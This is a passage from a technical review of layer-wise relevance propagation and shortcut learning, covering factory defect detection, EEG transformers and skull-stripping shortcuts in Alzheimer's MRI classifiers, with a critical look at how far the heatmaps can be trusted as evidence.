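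This is evidence that Barlow Twins uses a shortcut, and weaker evidence that SimCLR does. But on pictures without people, the supervised network lost 4.3 points, more than any of the other models, so part of the variation must have other causes. Barlow Twins also still chose the right label, out of 16, for about three quarters of the rebalanced pictures, all of which contain a person. Kauffmann and colleagues' claim that the models were unresponsive to fish features therefore can't be true of the final classifiers in general. Even when a heatmap highlights the person and not the fish, the classifier may still be using the fish.

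#### Noise in factory images

The same study found a shortcut without a fixed position in the image. The D2Neighbors system looks for manufacturing defects by comparing a picture with pictures of good products. LRP put most relevance on the defects and some on the background. Splitting the map into coarse and fine detail showed that the background relevance came mainly from fine-grained noise. When the team switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which removes such noise, the system missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. PatchCore, which uses features from a pre-trained network instead of raw pixels as D2Neighbors does, also got worse. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring the pictures before they entered the network raised it to 0.96.

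### Brain recordings with a heartbeat

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) used EEG to check AttnLRP on LaBraM, a transformer pre-trained on 2,500 hours of recordings. They fine-tuned the model to detect heartbeats, whose trace is strongest at the electrodes nearest the heart. The nearest electrode in their setup was Iz, low on the back of the head. The averaged maps from all five training runs placed the relevance at Iz, but its sign flipped between runs. The check therefore supports the location of the relevance but not its sign.

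Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues then trained the model to tell whether a person was moving, or imagining moving, the left or the right fist. Only two of five fine-tuned runs worked on new people, with accuracies above 70%. In many unsuccessful runs, relevance fell on electrodes near the eyes. They suspect that these networks had learned to use eye movements, because a marker on the left or right of the screen told people which fist to use. This shortcut would come from the new task, not from pre-training. Unlike the lesion study, theirs included networks trained from scratch, and the main relevance patterns appeared both with and without pre-training.

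The two successful runs relied on electrodes at the sides of the head, which are closer to brain areas for the face and eyes than to those for the hands. To test this reliance, the team trained 20 new networks without ten of these electrodes. Their median accuracy was 53.0%, compared with 73.6% for 20 networks with all electrodes. The networks evidently need these electrodes, although removing ten others would have been a useful control. The test does not show whether the signal comes from eye movements or intended hand movements, and it left the electrodes near the eyes in place.

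## Alzheimer's scans with the skull removed

Scans of real patients come with no mask showing which pixels a correct heatmap should highlight, so researchers often compare the heatmap with what doctors know about the disease. Alzheimer's disease kills brain cells, particularly in the inner part of the temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus. As the brain shrinks, its fluid-filled ventricles grow. A heatmap that highlights the hippocampus therefore looks right, but networks trained on one widely used collection of scans may get much of their accuracy from the outline of the brain, which a routine preparation step makes unusually sharp.

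### Heatmaps that agree with anatomy

In *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) used 475 scans from patients and 494 from healthy people. The scans came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a research collection from many American and Canadian hospitals. They trained a three-dimensional convolutional network that classified 88% of the test scans correctly, then explained its "Alzheimer's" score for every test scan, mainly with the alpha-1-beta-0 rule.

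A brain atlas let them add up the relevance in each region. The plain sum mostly followed the size of the region, so they also calculated two corrected measures:

density = (relevance in the region) / (number of voxels in the region)

gain = (relevance in the region) / (average relevance there in healthy people)

The regions with the highest gain were in the temporal lobe and included the hippocampus and the amygdala. Among correctly classified patients, LRP assigned more relevance to the hippocampus in those whose hippocampus was smaller, with a correlation of −0.56 between relevance and volume. Guided backpropagation showed no such link. Böhle and colleagues took this as a sign that LRP had at least partly traced the decision to meaningful regions, and suggested that the maps could help doctors.

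They also stressed that patients had much more relevance than healthy people. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because conservation ties total relevance to the score. Any working classifier gives patients higher scores for "Alzheimer's", so they would have more relevance even if LRP put all of it in the wrong place. The correlation with hippocampal volume may have a similar cause if patients with a small hippocampus tend to get higher scores. A shrunken hippocampus also has more dark fluid around it, which could be given more relevance under a rule that highlights edges.

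Böhle and colleagues acknowledged that they had no ground truth and could not make causal claims. They suggested removing the supposedly important regions and retraining the network.

### Agreement as a number

Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, replaced the visual comparison with a measurement. They combined 77 earlier studies, covering 3,817 people, into one map of the regions that the disease affects. They then trained networks on scans from 502 ADNI participants and averaged the heatmaps for each method. The Dice score measures how far two regions A and B overlap:

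Dice = 2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The overlap score is 1 for identical regions and 0 for separate ones. Integrated gradients scored 0.550, LRP with β = 0.5 scored 0.502, and the weights of a simple linear classifier scored 0.479. For each method, the researchers tried 850 combinations of smoothing and threshold and reported the one that best matched the reference map used for scoring. They had also removed everything except grey matter from the scans, so relevance could not fall on the skull or the ventricles.

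Even a perfect Dice score would not show that a map is faithful, because a network may need only some of the regions the disease changes. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this with synthetic data, in which they brightened the hippocampus in half of 10,000 images. LRP's overlap with the hippocampus was 0.77 when the images came from 250 people and 0.58 when they all came from one person. Integrated gradients scored 0.80 and 0.70 in the same two cases.

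### Predictions tied to one brain region

A stricter test comes from Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, whose team included Kerstin Ritter, the senior author of the 2019 study. They used about 45,000 scans from the UK Biobank, a large health database, and trained networks to predict measurements such as the volume of the hippocampus. Brain measurements rise and fall together, so a network could guess this volume from the ventricles, and a faithful map would then highlight the ventricles. To prevent this, the researchers corrected each measurement:

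1. Collect related measurements from other brain regions.
2. Extract the main patterns of variation that those measurements share.
3. Use these patterns to predict the target measurement.
4. Keep only the part that they fail to predict, and train the network on that.

When the researchers blanked out the target region and trained new networks, almost all ability to predict the corrected measurement disappeared. Relevance far from the region should therefore be an error. They counted how often a map had strong relevance more than 2 cm outside it. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of a scan, served as a comparison:

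| Target | LRP, range over four composites | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of the hippocampus | 0.41–0.72 | 0.00 |
| Volume of the caudate | 0.29–0.59 | 0.00 |
| Thickness of the short insular gyrus | 0.86–0.99 | 0.04 |
| Area of the gyrus rectus | 0.08–0.22 | 0.02 |

Gradient × input, which is closely related to LRP-0, also did well, so the problem seems to come from the particular rules and not from relevance propagation in general. Siegel and colleagues suspect that the alpha-beta and alpha-1-beta-0 rules pull relevance towards high-contrast borders, such as those between brain tissue and the ventricles.

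The correction has a side effect that they acknowledge. To predict the remaining part of a measurement, a network has to estimate the general state of the brain and subtract it, which turns distant regions into suppressors. Some of the relevance assigned to those regions could therefore be faithful. But gradient methods also respond to suppressors, and they rarely highlighted distant regions on the same networks.

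These errors are a particular problem for anyone who judges maps by what experts expect. The ventricles grow in Alzheimer's disease, so a neurologist would probably approve of a map that highlights them, even if the rule did so only because of their sharp borders. Siegel and colleagues give an example from multiple sclerosis, in which the ventricles also grow. They used LRP and SmoothGrad to explain a network that estimates age from brain scans. According to LRP, the ventricles contributed more to the estimate in patients than in healthy people, but according to SmoothGrad they contributed less, and an expert could find a reason to believe either map.

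### Eight versions of the same scans

*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* studies the problem by changing the images and retraining the network. Skull-stripping is a common preparation step in which software finds the brain and blacks out everything else. This removes the scalp, eyes and neck but also creates a sharp edge around the brain. The researchers, from the Medical University of Graz, suspected that networks learn from this edge.

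They selected 990 ADNI scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy people, matched by age and sex, and warped every scan to fit a standard brain. They kept one set with normal grey levels and made three in black and white, in which every voxel above a threshold became white and the rest black. The thresholds were 13.75%, 27.5% and 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter. They prepared each of these four sets with and without the skull, which gave eight versions.

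The black-and-white images contain shapes but no contrast between grey and white matter. At the lowest threshold, a skull-stripped brain is little more than a silhouette. The ventricles become useful to the network at the middle threshold, and the hippocampus at the highest.

For each version, the team trained a small network 30 times, using ten divisions of the data and three random starting points. They computed heatmaps with the alpha-1-beta-0 rule and compared them with those of the network trained on skull-stripped scans with normal grey levels. To calculate the overlap in the table, they took the voxels that hold the top 40% of the relevance in each map, then divided the number of voxels found in both sets by the number found in at least one.

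| Version | Accuracy | Correlation with reference maps | Overlap with reference maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| With skull, grey levels | 71.1% | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| With skull, 13.75% | 62.5% | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| With skull, 27.5% | 72.7% | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| With skull, 41.25% | 78.0% | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Skull-stripped, grey levels (reference) | 81.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Skull-stripped, 13.75% | 78.1% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Skull-stripped, 27.5% | 79.6% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
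| Skull-stripped, 41.25% | 81.6% | 0.51 | 0.26 |

Removing the skull raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and then removing the grey levels lowered it by at most 3.5 points. The comparison is clearest at the lowest threshold, where accuracy was 78.1% for near-silhouettes of the brain and 62.5% for the same scans with the skull.

The team checked the differences with exact McNemar tests, which compare two networks on the same images and count only the images that exactly one of them classified correctly. If the networks are equally good, each should be right on about half of these. A split of 10 to 2 or more uneven, for example, would then occur about 4% of the time.

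After correction for the number of tests, 120 of 600 comparisons with the reference network were significant. Only 13 of these involved the skull-stripped black-and-white versions, and 7 involved the version that kept the skull and had the highest threshold. The remaining 100 involved the other three versions that kept the skull.

The lack of significant differences does not prove that the skull-stripped versions are equally informative. The smallest significant gap in accuracy was about 10 points, so these tests could easily miss a real loss of 3 or 4 points. Each test set also includes scans from only about 54 people, and the significance test treats repeated scans of one person as independent.

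### What the retraining adds to the heatmaps

The average heatmaps for the networks given skull-stripped scans concentrated relevance at the edge of the tissue. From this and the similarity scores, the team concluded that the networks rely mainly on the volume and outline of the brain.

The heatmaps alone would only weakly support this conclusion. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule produces maps that barely depend on the network's upper layers and may just follow strong edges. All skull-stripped versions of a scan have the same sharp outline, so their maps could look alike even if the networks used different features. It is also hard to say whether a correlation of 0.58 between heatmaps is high without comparing two networks trained on identical images from different random starts.

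How similar the heatmaps appear also depends on the measure used. At the lowest threshold, the maps for scans with the skull had a structural similarity of 0.87 to the reference maps but a correlation of only 0.08. Both sets of maps are probably dark almost everywhere, which counts as agreement in a patch-by-patch comparison.

The accuracies do not depend on any propagation rule. They show that brain shape is enough to classify most scans and that skull-stripping makes shape easier to use. But the black-and-white images required training new networks, as in ROAR, and the original network, trained on normal grey levels, may have learned something else. Only the heatmaps connect the result to that network, so the two kinds of evidence support each other, but neither is conclusive.

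### Shortcut or sign of disease

Brain shape is strongly related to Alzheimer's disease, whereas a copyright tag is unrelated to horses. In an earlier Graz study, *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (Tinauer, Heber and colleagues, 2022), a logistic regression that used only the volumes of the whole brain, the grey matter and the ventricles reached a balanced accuracy of 82.0%. The best network trained on skull-stripped scans reached 82.1%. A network that measures shrinkage from the brain's outline may therefore be using real evidence, even though software drew the outline.

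The outline can also contain errors. For example, if the software that removes the skull tends to leave a wider margin around shrunken brains, the network could learn the width of the margin. That would be a shortcut, because another program might leave a different margin. A heatmap would be bright at the edge of the brain whether the network had learned the margin or the shrinkage itself.

Skull-stripping may also help simply by removing noise and irrelevant features. *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* suggests this explanation, after reporting that skull-stripping raised the accuracy of an MRI classifier from 78.2% to 82.0%. On this explanation, the new edge does not cause the improvement.

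The Graz group's proposed remedy gives this explanation some support. Relevance-guided training shows the network the whole scan but rewards it for keeping LRP relevance R inside a brain mask M:

loss = classification error − Σᵢ Rᵢ · Mᵢ

In the 2022 study, with scans aligned linearly to a standard brain, balanced accuracy was 74.3% with the skull, 79.5% after skull-stripping and 86.2% with relevance guidance. In *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on scans that reflect the amount of iron in the tissue. The accuracies, in the same order, were 64.2%, 77.0% and 75.9%. Relevance guidance improved accuracy about as much as skull-stripping did, or more, without an artificial edge in the input, though the guided networks may still have used the brain's natural border.

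The guided networks' heatmaps look more plausible, with relevance in deep brain tissue near the ventricles. But training rewarded the networks for producing such maps, so the maps are not independent evidence of what the networks use. A network could learn to produce these maps under the alpha-1-beta-0 rule while still using information from outside the mask.

### Scans from another hospital

If brain outline is a shortcut, its advantage should shrink on scans from elsewhere. The skull-stripping team ran this test on their own hospital's data, with 358 scans from patients and 401 from healthy people. The supplement to *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* gives these accuracies:

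| Version | With skull: ADNI | With skull: Graz | Skull-stripped: ADNI | Skull-stripped: Graz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey levels | 71.1% | 72.3% | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| 13.75% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 78.1% | 58.5% |
| 27.5% | 72.7% | 51.9% | 79.6% | 52.2% |
| 41.25% | 78.0% | 69.5% | 81.6% | about 68% |

With normal grey levels, the advantage of skull-stripping fell from 10.5 points in ADNI to 0.6 in Graz, as one would expect if the network had learned a shortcut. The team also found that skull-stripped brains differed systematically in volume between the two collections, although the preparation steps were identical, and suggested that this might explain the losses.

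That explanation is incomplete. At the middle threshold, accuracy also fell to about chance with the skull still present, where the team saw no such difference in volume. Black-and-white images may transfer badly for another reason, perhaps because scanners differ in brightness and a fixed threshold therefore separates different tissue. A loss of accuracy also doesn't prove that the network had learned something unrelated to the disease. A small brain can be a real sign of Alzheimer's in both places, even if the size cutoff a network learned fits only one of them.

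Controlled changes to the outline would separate these possibilities better. Researchers could take one scan, strip the skull with two different programs or move the edge of the mask by a voxel, and record how the network's score changes. Because the brain is the same in each copy, any change in the score comes from the preparation. They could then apply one program to scans of the same patient from different years, in which the tissue itself has shrunk. If the network measures the disease, its score should change much more between years than between preparations. The Graz team recommends that developers routinely test how sensitive their models are to preparation steps before clinical use, but the study does not report an experiment that changes only the outline.
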